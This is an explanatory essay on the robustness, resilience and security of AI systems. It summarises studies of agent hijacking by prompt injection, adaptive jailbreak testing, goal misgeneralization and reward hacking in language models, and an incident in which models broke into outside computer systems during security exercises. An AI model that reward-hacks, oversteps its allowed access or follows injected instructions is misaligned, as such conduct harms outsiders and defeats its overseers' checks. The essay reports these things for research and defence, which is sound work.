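The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that some failures are irreversible. If a program misses a fast-growing tumour and the patient dies, retraining the program doesn't help that patient. Some AI researchers worry about much larger failures, such as people permanently losing control of a very capable system. Sun and colleagues concede that biological systems can tolerate the failure of individuals, but advanced AI systems "cannot afford irreversible catastrophic errors".

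Preventing failures can reduce harm more than recovering from them faster, even when irreversible failures are rare. Suppose a system has ten ordinary failures a year, each doing 100 units of harm, and a 1% yearly chance of an irreversible failure that does a million units. The expected yearly harm is 1,000 units from ordinary failures and 10,000 from the irreversible one. Faster recovery might prevent 90% of the ordinary harm, which would reduce the total from 11,000 to 10,100. Halving the rate of every kind of failure would reduce it to 5,500. Without the risk of irreversible failure, faster recovery would reduce harm more, leaving 100 units compared with 500 if the failure rate were halved.

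A defender of resilience can best reply that the objection applies mainly to rebound. Graceful extensibility happens before a collapse, when human readers take over or a grid operator notices that spare capacity is running out. Holling's resilience is also about staying inside the boundary, and he used the fish of the Great Lakes to show that a system may not return after crossing it. People who use the word in these senses are already trying to avoid the final failure.

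Another reply is that small failures often come before large ones. If doctors find a program's misreadings of unfamiliar scans while they can still check its work, the hospital can stop using it before anyone is seriously hurt. Many accidents do follow this pattern, but nobody can count on it. A system might work well until it receives one rare input. The forecasts for Hurricane Lee, from models trained without data on strong storms, gave no sign that anything was wrong.

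The objection also applies to robustness, which offers no protection against an irreversible failure outside the stated domain. Bennis and colleagues overstate the case for resilience when they call it "the only viable solution" for events beyond a system's prior knowledge. People can also limit what a system is allowed to do, or decide not to use it where a mistake would be final. For example, a hospital that requires a doctor to sign every cancer diagnosis doesn't need to predict how its program will fail.

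The objection is therefore right that faster recovery doesn't justify accepting more failures when some failures are permanent. Recovery can still help in these cases, because a system that has just survived one failure may soon face another.

### Learning without suffering

A related objection to antifragility is that if a system improves only through shocks, somebody has to suffer them. For example, patients should not be harmed so that a diagnosis program can learn about new kinds of tumour.

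Jin and Lee reply that most of the shocks can be artificial. In high-stakes fields they recommend simulations, isolated test networks and gradual releases to small groups of users. They also want developers to study near misses and share reports of new weaknesses, so that organisations can learn from each other's failures. Woods describes companies running large computer systems that treat small real failures as opportunities to learn. After each one, staff work out what happened without blaming anyone, though they expect the next failure to be quite different.

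The power-grid experiment supports part of this reply. The learned disturbance exposed a severe weakness in the agent without cutting off anyone's power. But Tjhay and colleagues tested an agent that had already finished training and did not retrain it on what they found. Their results show that a simulated shock can reveal a weakness, but not whether learning from that shock would protect the agent against a different one.

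Simulations also leave out some failures. The simulated grid contains only those that its physics and disturbance programs can produce, and the wind tunnel's attacker can change only what its designers allow. Sun and colleagues therefore feed real incidents back into the tunnel, which helps with later cases, but only after someone has experienced the first. Gradual releases expose fewer people to a fault but are also less likely to reveal it. If a fault affects one scan in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 scans has less than a 10% chance of encountering it.

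Learning from shocks can go wrong even if nobody gets hurt. A system that adapts in use may draw the wrong lesson from an unusual event, and someone could stage events to mislead it. Every change also makes earlier tests weaker evidence about the current version. Sun and colleagues warn that a system which forms its own goals may drift from the intended ones as it adapts, and they would test that process continuously, like everything else. Developers can reduce these risks by letting a system learn only from copies of incidents, in a test environment, and checking the new version before release. The system then learns more slowly, and in the meantime users depend on its existing robustness and human backup.

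## Security: defending against someone who chooses the inputs

Security against someone who chooses a system's inputs, for example by staging incidents, starts with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The hospital's threat model might describe a patient who wants a false diagnosis so that an insurer will pay for treatment. This patient knows which program the hospital uses but not its parameters, and can alter an image file brought from another clinic but can't tamper with the hospital's scanners.

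Changing any part of this description changes what the hospital has to do. If only outside files are at risk, a doctor can read those and leave the rest to the program, but that is not enough if the attacker might be a member of staff. Calling the program "secure" without a threat model is like calling it "robust" without a domain, because the threat model defines the domain as every input the attacker could submit.

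### The boundary with safety

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, for example from bugs, unfamiliar inputs or badly stated goals, and security concerns deliberate attacks. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which the receiver recalculates to check for damage from noise. But an attacker could make the same change to the message as noise would and calculate a new checksum to match. A message authentication code prevents this because calculating it requires a secret key.

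*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also compares what each field protects. Safety traditionally protects people and their surroundings from the system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Both can fail in a single incident. If someone hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, the hijacking is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure.

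These two ways of drawing the boundary can classify the same case differently. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a fraud, the harm is deliberate, which suggests a security problem. But nobody has damaged the chatbot, and the victims are members of the public, which suggests a safety problem. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 counted malicious use as a safety risk. Intent can also be unclear, since some users give a chatbot hostile inputs only out of curiosity or for fun.

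Much of this dispute is about words, but the choice of words can determine who gets funding. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. Security also differs in substance, because an attacker will look for a new weakness after engineers fix one. Past failures are therefore a poor guide to future ones. Qi and colleagues also point out that an attacker may be able to trigger a one-in-a-million failure every time.

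### Average loss and worst-case loss

The difference can be written as two formulas. Let ℓ be the loss from an answer, such as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right:

expected loss = average of ℓ(m(x), y) over inputs drawn from D

worst-case loss = maximum of ℓ(m(x), y) over inputs in R

Here m(x) is the model's answer to input x, and y is the correct answer. D is the distribution of inputs in ordinary use, and R is the set of inputs an attacker can reach. An input's probability affects the expected loss but not the worst-case loss.

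A program that misreads 4% of scans has an expected loss of 0.04. Its worst-case loss is 1 if the attacker can reach even one misread scan, so a program with one reachable error scores the same as a program with thousands. The worst-case loss is more informative if ℓ measures harm, because then a program whose worst error is an unnecessary second scan scores better than one whose worst error is a missed tumour.

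*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses a measure between average loss and worst-case loss. It draws an ordinary input, finds the greatest loss that any change within a fixed distance could cause, and averages the results over many inputs. If a program misreads 4% of unaltered scans, and allowed changes could make it misread another 30%, this loss is 0.34. This measure is appropriate when an attacker has to start from a particular scan, such as their own. An attacker who can start from any scan needs only one that works, so the worst case matters more.

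Nobody can calculate these maximums exactly for a large network. Testers instead run a search and record the worst result it finds, which may be far better than the true worst case. Uesato and colleagues tested published defences with a stronger search. On one set of small photographs, a defence called PixelDefend had kept 75% accuracy under the original, weaker search, compared with 47% for a network trained on adversarial inputs. The stronger search cut PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10% but barely lowered the other network's, so the original scores had ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

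### One failure in a billion

Suppose one input in a billion makes a system fail. The chance that a million random tests include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

The test will therefore miss the failure 99.9% of the time. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

A guided search uses each result to choose the next input. Suppose each input consists of 30 switches, which gives about 1.07 billion combinations, and only one combination causes the failure. If the system reports a score that rises with every switch in the failing position, a tester can flip the switches one at a time, keep the flips that raise the score, and reach the failure in about 30 tests. If the score gives no clue, the tester can only guess and will need over 500 million tests on average. A guided search is therefore faster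 than guessing only if the system's behaviour gives some clue to where the failure is. Neural networks often give such clues because their scores usually change gradually as the input changes.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a guided search found points on the spheres that it misclassified. On average, the nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

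They also proved that, for this task, any model with a small error rate must have errors close to most points. The greatest possible average distance to the nearest error is roughly:

Φ⁻¹(1 − e) / √n

Here e is the error rate on the inner sphere, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion raises the distance to only about 0.27, so even a very large improvement in average performance means an attacker has to move an input only slightly further to cause an error.

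Average and worst-case loss can move in opposite directions. Gilmer and colleagues started training a simpler network from settings that made no errors. As training continued, its average loss fell but its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors.

Real images don't lie evenly on a sphere, so this result doesn't prove that robust image recognition is impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial inputs by itself. The result does show that a model can make no errors on 20 million test inputs and still fail close to almost every input.

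### The case for the security framing

The argument for treating AI safety as a security problem goes roughly like this:

1. Someone or something will search for a system's failures.
2. A search can find failures that random tests miss.
3. Whoever is searching will adapt to the defences they meet.

If so, a claim that a system is safe should hold against an opponent who knows its defences and adapts to them.

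The spheres are good evidence for the second premise. Whether the first holds depends on the system. Spam filters face opponents every day, but few people would gain from fooling a program that reads retinal scans. The searcher may also be an AI system looking for a plan with a high score, which is one reason some researchers think alignment needs adversarial robustness.

Tests of AI agents provide the best evidence for the third premise. These agents are language models that can act for a user, for example by reading email and sending replies. Someone can hijack an agent by putting instructions in the material it reads. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, measured this risk with the UK AI Security Institute (originally the AI Safety Institute). CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time on an agent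 using a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the testers developed new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The model hadn't changed, so the 11% result mostly showed that it could handle old attacks.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The 80% rate therefore suggests that some attacks failed on every attempt. A single average doesn't show whether an agent consistently resists an attack or was lucky once.

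*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who adapted to each one, and the attackers defeated all 12. In one comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models and hide the attack from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. A low rate can mislead, because someone who could make 1,000 independent attempts, with a 0.5% chance of success each time, would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

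Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their results an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability. They do so because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while most real attackers know less. But the rates average over people of very different skill, and a few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better than the average.

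CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Testers who collect their attacks from weak models will therefore tend to overestimate how robust strong models are.

I think the argument succeeds for systems that strangers can try to fool cheaply and repeatedly.

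 It is weaker where attempts are expensive or where few people have a motive.

### Small changes and real attackers

Much of the early research on defending neural networks used a threat model that fits hardly any real attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change its pixels only by a small mathematical distance. Many of these papers presented their defences as improvements in security.

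Gilmer and colleagues replied that real attackers seldom care whether a change is small. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The researchers sorted attackers by the limits they actually face and looked for a realistic example of each type.

| Limit on the attacker | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can notice the change | None found |
| The content stays the same | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
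| The input doesn't look suspicious | Getting a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| The input contains a certain kind of content | Sending advertisements past a spam filter |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A defence against small changes may give no protection against other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits by altering only the background of each image. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

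Such defences can also make ordinary errors more common. Suppose a defended diagnosis program misreads 10% of unaltered scans, while the original misreads 4%. An attacker who submits unaltered scans until one is misread would need about 10 attempts against the defended program and 25 against the original.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present. Suppose the original program gets 96% of ordinary scans right and no altered ones, while the defended program gets 90% and 50%. If attackers submit a share q of all scans, the two programs are equally accurate when 6(1 − q) = 50q, or q ≈ 11%. If an error on an altered scan does ten times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one, the defence is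 worthwhile once q passes about 1.2%. In a real comparison that Goodfellow cited, the break-even point was 7.1%.

### Unclear goals and weak tests

Attackers can give a language model any text they like, so the old limit on them no longer applies, but a successful attack is also harder to define. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers may repeat the mistakes of the image era, when, by their account, over 50 defences were published that later tests broke.

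Their main complaint is that tests don't separate whether a model has the right aims from whether it keeps to them under attack. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. But some models do this when nobody is attacking them, because their developers never trained them not to. A low score then reflects a design choice and is little evidence about robustness. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, these benchmarks lack a settled target.

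Schwinn and colleagues also doubt the measurements. Testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a company may change that judge without notice. Automatic searches are worse than skilled people at finding failures, so they make models look more robust than they are.

They propose simpler tests with clear answers. Developers could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Testers would know that a successful input exists and wouldn't need to judge whether they had found it. They also want separate tests for separate harms, open models that other researchers can study, and public rankings based on shared methods.

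Simple tests like the hidden key answer a different question from the studies of realistic attackers that Gilmer and colleagues recommend, so the two don't have to conflict. The hidden key is a good way to compare search methods, because a better method will find it more often. It can't show that a hospital's program is secure, since no one attacking the hospital is looking for that key. Schwinn and colleagues concede that simple tests may widen the gap between research and real threats. It would be a mistake to report success on such a test as protection against real attackers, as many of the earlier papers did.

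They expected few outsiders to retest language-model defences because of the cost, but Nasr and colleagues retested 12 later the same year. Adaptive testing has since spread. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests its own defence with a second language model that revises its attempts based on each reply. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models, so that developers can't prepare for a fixed set of attacks.

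Another proposal is to prove part of the security claim and measure the rest. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) gives a proof about a boundary around the model that is meant to stop any input from authorising an action. All 12 adaptive attempts to authorise one failed. That alone would be weak evidence, because an attack that worked 20% of the time would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. Most of the support for the claim therefore has to come from the proof, which covers only what happens at the boundary. Testing is still needed to find out whether an attacker can make the model give a misleading answer.

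### Disasters without an attacker

Nobody attacked the hospital whose program failed on a new scanner or the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco's power cut, so a threat model about altered image files would have covered neither failure.

Defenders of the security framing can reply that testers may search for accidents the way attackers search for weaknesses. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It typically fell about once in 110,000 random trials. The researchers trained a second program to predict falls, using records from earlier versions of the humanoid, which had fallen more often. They then tested the starting positions that this program rated most dangerous and typically found a fall within 33 trials. For a simulated racing car, the method reduced the number of trials needed to find a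 failure from about 1,000 to 5.

They chose only from starting positions that could arise in normal use, so the failures were possible accidents. They could also correct for choosing dangerous positions by giving each result less weight the more they had favoured its starting position. This let them estimate the ordinary failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, from 15,000 trials instead of 510,000. A guided search can therefore help measure expected loss as well as worst-case loss. But it works only if the final system fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures, and it can't test conditions that the simulator leaves out.

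The reply supports using the methods of security, which is different from making security the aim. A defence that attackers can get past may still prevent accidents. For example, Qi and colleagues point out that training chatbots to avoid harmful answers clearly reduces accidental harm, even though determined people can get around it. Someone who judged this training only by the worst case would call it a failure and might remove it, leaving ordinary users worse off.

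### Who is protected

If security means protecting the system, a company can improve security without making anyone else safer. The supplier of a diagnosis program could keep its parameters secret, encrypt its data and shut out every intruder, while the program still missed tumours. Lin and colleagues accept that a medical system can be secure against data theft but unsafe because of its biases. They also count a company's intellectual property among the things worth protecting, although it matters much more to the company than to patients.

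The security framing also affects which failures count. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute over people who trick a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb. Critics say the answers are too naive to be dangerous. In security terms, the chatbot has still failed, because someone got past a safeguard. Counting such failures is a sensible way to prepare for more capable models whose answers would be dangerous. But a company that counts only broken safeguards could report steady progress without knowing whether harm to the public has fallen.

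Qi and colleagues reply that security is often a precondition for safety. Passengers are not safe in a car that strangers can take over, and a filter for dangerous answers doesn't protect people if anyone can switch it off. This is true, but a secure system can still be unsafe.

A better reply is that a threat model can name anyone as the party to protect. The hospital's threat model could list "patients receive correct diagnoses" ahead of "nobody copies the program". It could also list the supplier as a possible attacker, since a supplier might hide poor test results to keep a contract. But companies usually write their own threat models and have little reason to list themselves as possible attackers. They may also have a genuine security reason for secrecy because, as Lin and colleagues note, openness that helps people check a system can also reveal its weaknesses to attackers. An outside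 body that can see the test results in confidence would reduce this conflict, as long as it answers to the public rather than the supplier.

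## Robust abilities and robust goals

Even without an attack, a system can do harm by doing the wrong thing well. Suppose a hospital trains a program to sort its queue of scans so that doctors read the urgent ones first. In the training records, the urgent scans were exactly those from the emergency department, so the program learns to put that department first. The hospital then opens an urgent-care clinic. The program sorts the longer queue as quickly and consistently as before, but a clinic patient with a suspected stroke waits behind everyone from the emergency department.

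If the hospital measures robustness by speed and consistency, this program passes. To deal with cases like this, some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, distinguish two kinds of robustness.

### Two kinds of robustness

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) distinguished two ways a system can fail in a new situation. It can lose its abilities, or it can keep them and use them for a different objective. Paul Christiano had earlier called these benign and malign failures. The table applies this distinction to the scan queue after the clinic opens.

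| | Keeps the intended goal | Pursues another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its abilities | Urgent scans come first, wherever they are from | Emergency-department scans come first |
| Loses its abilities | The program aims for urgent scans but often misjudges them | The order is close to random |

So more robustness is not always better. Staff would probably notice a randomly ordered queue within hours, but one that puts the emergency department first looks as if it works. Mikulik suggested that people might sometimes prefer a system to become totally confused in new situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a related warning about agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. Better predictions make such an agent less clumsy, but if it scores results wrongly, they also help it achieve the wrong results.

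*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the two axes. The base objective is the one developers train a system on, and the behavioural objective is the one the system appears to pursue.

- An agent is robust if it performs well on the base objective even outside its training conditions.
- It is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective in those conditions.
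- It is objective robust if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective.

The queue program is capability robust but not objective robust. One commenter on Hubinger's post objected that "well" is unclear, since no agent can perform well under every possible change. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the definitions give a target but no domain or tolerance.

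The definition of the behavioural objective is harder to fix. Hubinger defines it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's reward from its behaviour, would recover. But any behaviour is perfect for some objective. A robot that keeps driving into a wall could be perfectly pursuing the goal of hitting walls, and by that reasoning no system ever fails in ability. Readers of *2-D Robustness* had this argument about an image classifier that mislabels a panda. One called it a failure of ability, and another asked why it wasn't a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. The most useful reply was that people can often tell incompetence from a wrong goal by experiment, for example by retraining a system slightly or changing its instructions to see whether it had the missing ability all along.

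### The coin experiment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. In new conditions, the trained agent may still act capably but earn little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first clear demonstrations of this failure, which is called goal misgeneralization.

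Their best-known test used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. They trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

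Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels made this failure much rarer. An agent trained without those levels still missed the coin less often than one that could not see it would have, so it had learned something about coins.

The agent's goal is less clear. One part of the network chose its moves, and another estimated how much reward was coming. The estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. If it had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there, but it kept going right in all 114 cases. The two parts of the network had apparently learned different wrong goals, which is a reason to be careful when talking about "the" goal of a trained system.

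Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the definition measurable in a grid of 400 squares. They compared two explanations of an agent's path through the grid, that it was heading for some goal and that it was following fixed rules. The first explanation had a probability of 99.99% both for paths to the right place and for paths to the wrong place, but only 7% for paths on which the agent had lost its way. The probability separates lost ability from a wrong goal, and the reward then shows whether the goal was right. However, they constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable for anything larger.

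The reward in CoinRun was correct, so this would be a robustness problem, not a specification problem, under Krakovna and colleagues' older scheme. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to systems trained by any method.

### Language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of the coin experiment for language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models on them, with the right answer always at option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the score from always choosing A. The same model got 67% right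 when it was trained on questions with shuffled answers.

The models often kept their ability despite such scores. They wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a second language model judged whether it was correct. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the judge found correct reasoning followed by the wrong option on 66% of questions, compared with 6% after training on shuffled answers. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave 19% and zero. Both methods found the effect, but their results differ enough that its size is uncertain.

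The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions on topics such as biology and management, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. After 200 more training steps with shuffled maths answers, the models from two of its three training runs still chose A on about 84% of these questions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar progression, from a shortcut on one task to a general habit of pursuing whatever earns reward.

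The two largest Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone did not prevent the failure. The experiment is good evidence that language models can learn this kind of shortcut. It is weak evidence about how often the best models do, because all ten models tested are small compared with the leading models of 2026.

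Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model to generalize badly. They taught a small language model two ways of responding to questions that were identical apart from a label, A or B. As "Alice", it answered A-labelled questions and refused B-labelled ones, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A-labelled questions. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B-labelled ones fell from 40% to zero. The model hadn't lost the ability to answer the B-labelled questions, because it was answering the same questions when they were labelled A.

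A simplified model of training explains why. Suppose a system is a mixture of fixed policies, and policy i is active with probability wᵢ. The expected reward in training is:

J = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

Here N is the number of policies and rᵢ is policy i's average reward on the training tasks. Training moves probability towards the policies with the highest rᵢ, and rᵢ doesn't depend on what a policy does on other tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely increases its lead over the other. In CoinRun, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward in training. If the simplified model applies, whichever was more likely at the start would win.

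The researchers built another model that resisted repeated retraining. Training it on tasks labelled 2025 left it performing badly on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027, and training it on 2026 tasks didn't improve its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who retrained it every year would see good results on the latest data, then find it performing badly again the next year. But the researchers planted these behaviours, so the results don't show how often such behaviours arise naturally.

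Four recent incidents fit the two-part scheme less neatly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described them in a 2026 assessment. During security exercises, its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They remained capable in these unforeseen conditions and kept working on the assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond it. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Its tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

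If robustness meant continuing to pursue the assigned task, these incidents would count as successes. The models failed by harming outsiders along the way, which their instructions had not told them to avoid.

### Training on the worst case

Goal misgeneralization may happen partly because training rewards good average performance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 1% of the optimum, this mouse is good enough. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse fails almost every time.

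The researchers proved more generally that if the situations that distinguish the two goals make up no more of the training than the error that training tolerates, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal.

Their remedy is to have a second program choose the mazes. It looks for those with the most regret, the gap between the mouse's result and the best possible one. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the second program can keep moving the cheese away from the corner. The researchers proved that if training gets within 1% of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the mouse will be within 1% of the best possible result on any mix of the allowed mazes. In practice, methods based on this idea produced the wrong goal less often than training on random mazes, but didn't eliminate it.

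The proof covers only mazes that the second program can build, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. Developers can check that assumption when the goal is cheese in a maze, but checking it is much harder for an AI that can find situations they never imagined.

### When the system's own ability changes

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asked whether a plan for a safe AI would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the AI turned out more or less capable than expected. The extreme condition here is the system's own ability (the modifier, in Freiesleben and Grote's terms), so a plan could fail even if every input were ordinary.

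A plan is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to defeat it. For example, developers might reward an AI for one thing and add restrictions so that the best way to earn the reward has a side effect they want. A more capable AI may find a way around the restrictions, and the side effect would then disappear. Garrabrant tests a plan by imagining that the AI actually maximises whatever it is optimising for, and asking whether the result would be acceptable.

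Robustness to scaling down matters for plans that work only if the AI is capable enough. Garrabrant imagines an AI that predicts people's reactions and does only what it predicts they would approve of. This might be safe if the predictions were perfect, but errors can compound when predictions build on each other. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and a decision depends on a chain of 100, the whole chain is right only about 37% of the time.

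Relative scale matters when one part of a system checks another. Suppose one part suggests plans and the other looks for problems in them. If developers improve only the first part, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses. The system is then less safe, although neither part has become worse.

Engineers can't test a system at a level of ability it hasn't reached, so claims about scaling up have to rely heavily on argument. Garrabrant accepted that this kind of robustness is very difficult. He wrote that people may have to depend on systems that lack it and be careful not to push them too far.

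### Must safety withstand a search for failures?

A highly capable system can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Adam Gleave and Euan McLean of FAR AI gave an example in 2023 involving KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their team trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. KataGo did better when it could examine more positions before each move. But even when it examined 10 million, far more than it needs for superhuman play, a later version of the opponent won 76% of games.

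Gleave and McLean think such weaknesses threaten most plans for aligning powerful AI, because these plans rely on helper models to train or judge the main system. In one common method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then learns to give answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, the language model will tend to learn to give them, even if it has no bad intentions. Reward models do give high scores to some gibberish, so developers penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

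The risk depends on how developers use the helper. Gleave and McLean rated it high when the helper's score is the training signal, and lower when the main system imitates people or the helper only inspects a finished system. But inspection can become a training signal by accident. If a company keeps adjusting its training until a model passes, it may end up with one that passes despite its flaws.

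They guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. "Solving" it meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

Others doubt that alignment needs adversarial robustness. In *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?*, a 2023 question thread on LessWrong, the user DragonGod accepted that public chatbots need it because some users try to break them, but couldn't see where the attacker would come from in other cases. DragonGod argued that an AI trying to get around its own safety measures is already unsafe, so its designers must have made a massive mistake earlier.

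One answer was that the attack comes from the AI's own planning, because a search for the highest-scoring plan tends to find mistakes in the scoring rule. Another participant compared this to a role-playing game in which players discover that the rules let them make enormous explosions from bread, garlic and a basic healing potion. The players aren't trying to hurt the person running the game, but they ruin the planned battles.

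The strongest reply in the thread is that a system with good goals wouldn't search this way. Human values don't work sensibly in every conceivable situation, but people manage because they don't go looking for the situations where their values break down. One participant imagined a genie writing a 30,000-word book, perfectly optimised to convince you that it contains a solution to alignment. You can recognise that being convinced by this book would be poor evidence that the solution is real, and a capable AI could be similarly wary of its own blind spots. Alex Turner draws a related distinction in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. An AI that cares about diamonds has no reason to look for errors in how someone rates its diamond-making plans, unlike an AI that cares only about getting high ratings.

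This is a good reply for a system that already has good goals, but developers first have to produce one. The training algorithm searches for high scores, has no values to hold it back, and can find weaknesses quickly. The program that attacked KataGo started as a random network and was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% of that time against a version hardened against such attacks. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* adds that even an AI that shares human values might do great harm if it is powerful and something can trigger erratic behaviour.

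Average-case reliability might still be enough during training. A reward model only has to be right about the answers the language model is currently giving. If people keep checking these answers and correcting the reward model, each trick should earn rewards only briefly. Gleave and McLean accept that this helps as long as the tricks don't fool people too, but they worry that the main system will find new ones faster than people can respond. Whether they are right depends largely on how well each correction generalizes, especially if the errors have a heavy tail.

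This dispute is partly about words. "Adversarially robust" can suggest a defence against someone actively trying to cause harm. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought alignment often needs something weaker, that selecting harder for a stand-in measure should still produce more of what people actually want. Someone could accept this weaker requirement without accepting that alignment needs a defence against an adversary.

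The rest of the disagreement is about how much searching will take place. A worst-case loss covers every input in a stated set, and the two sides differ over how large that set has to be. Safety properties should hold for the inputs that a system and its training are likely to reach by searching. That set is smaller than all conceivable inputs but far larger than a random sample would cover. In 2023, one participant could reasonably exempt language models because they had no planning module. The case for exempting them is now much weaker, because developers train these models by reinforcement learning, and in Anthropic's incidents the models worked on their own for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time.

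### Whether a better target is enough

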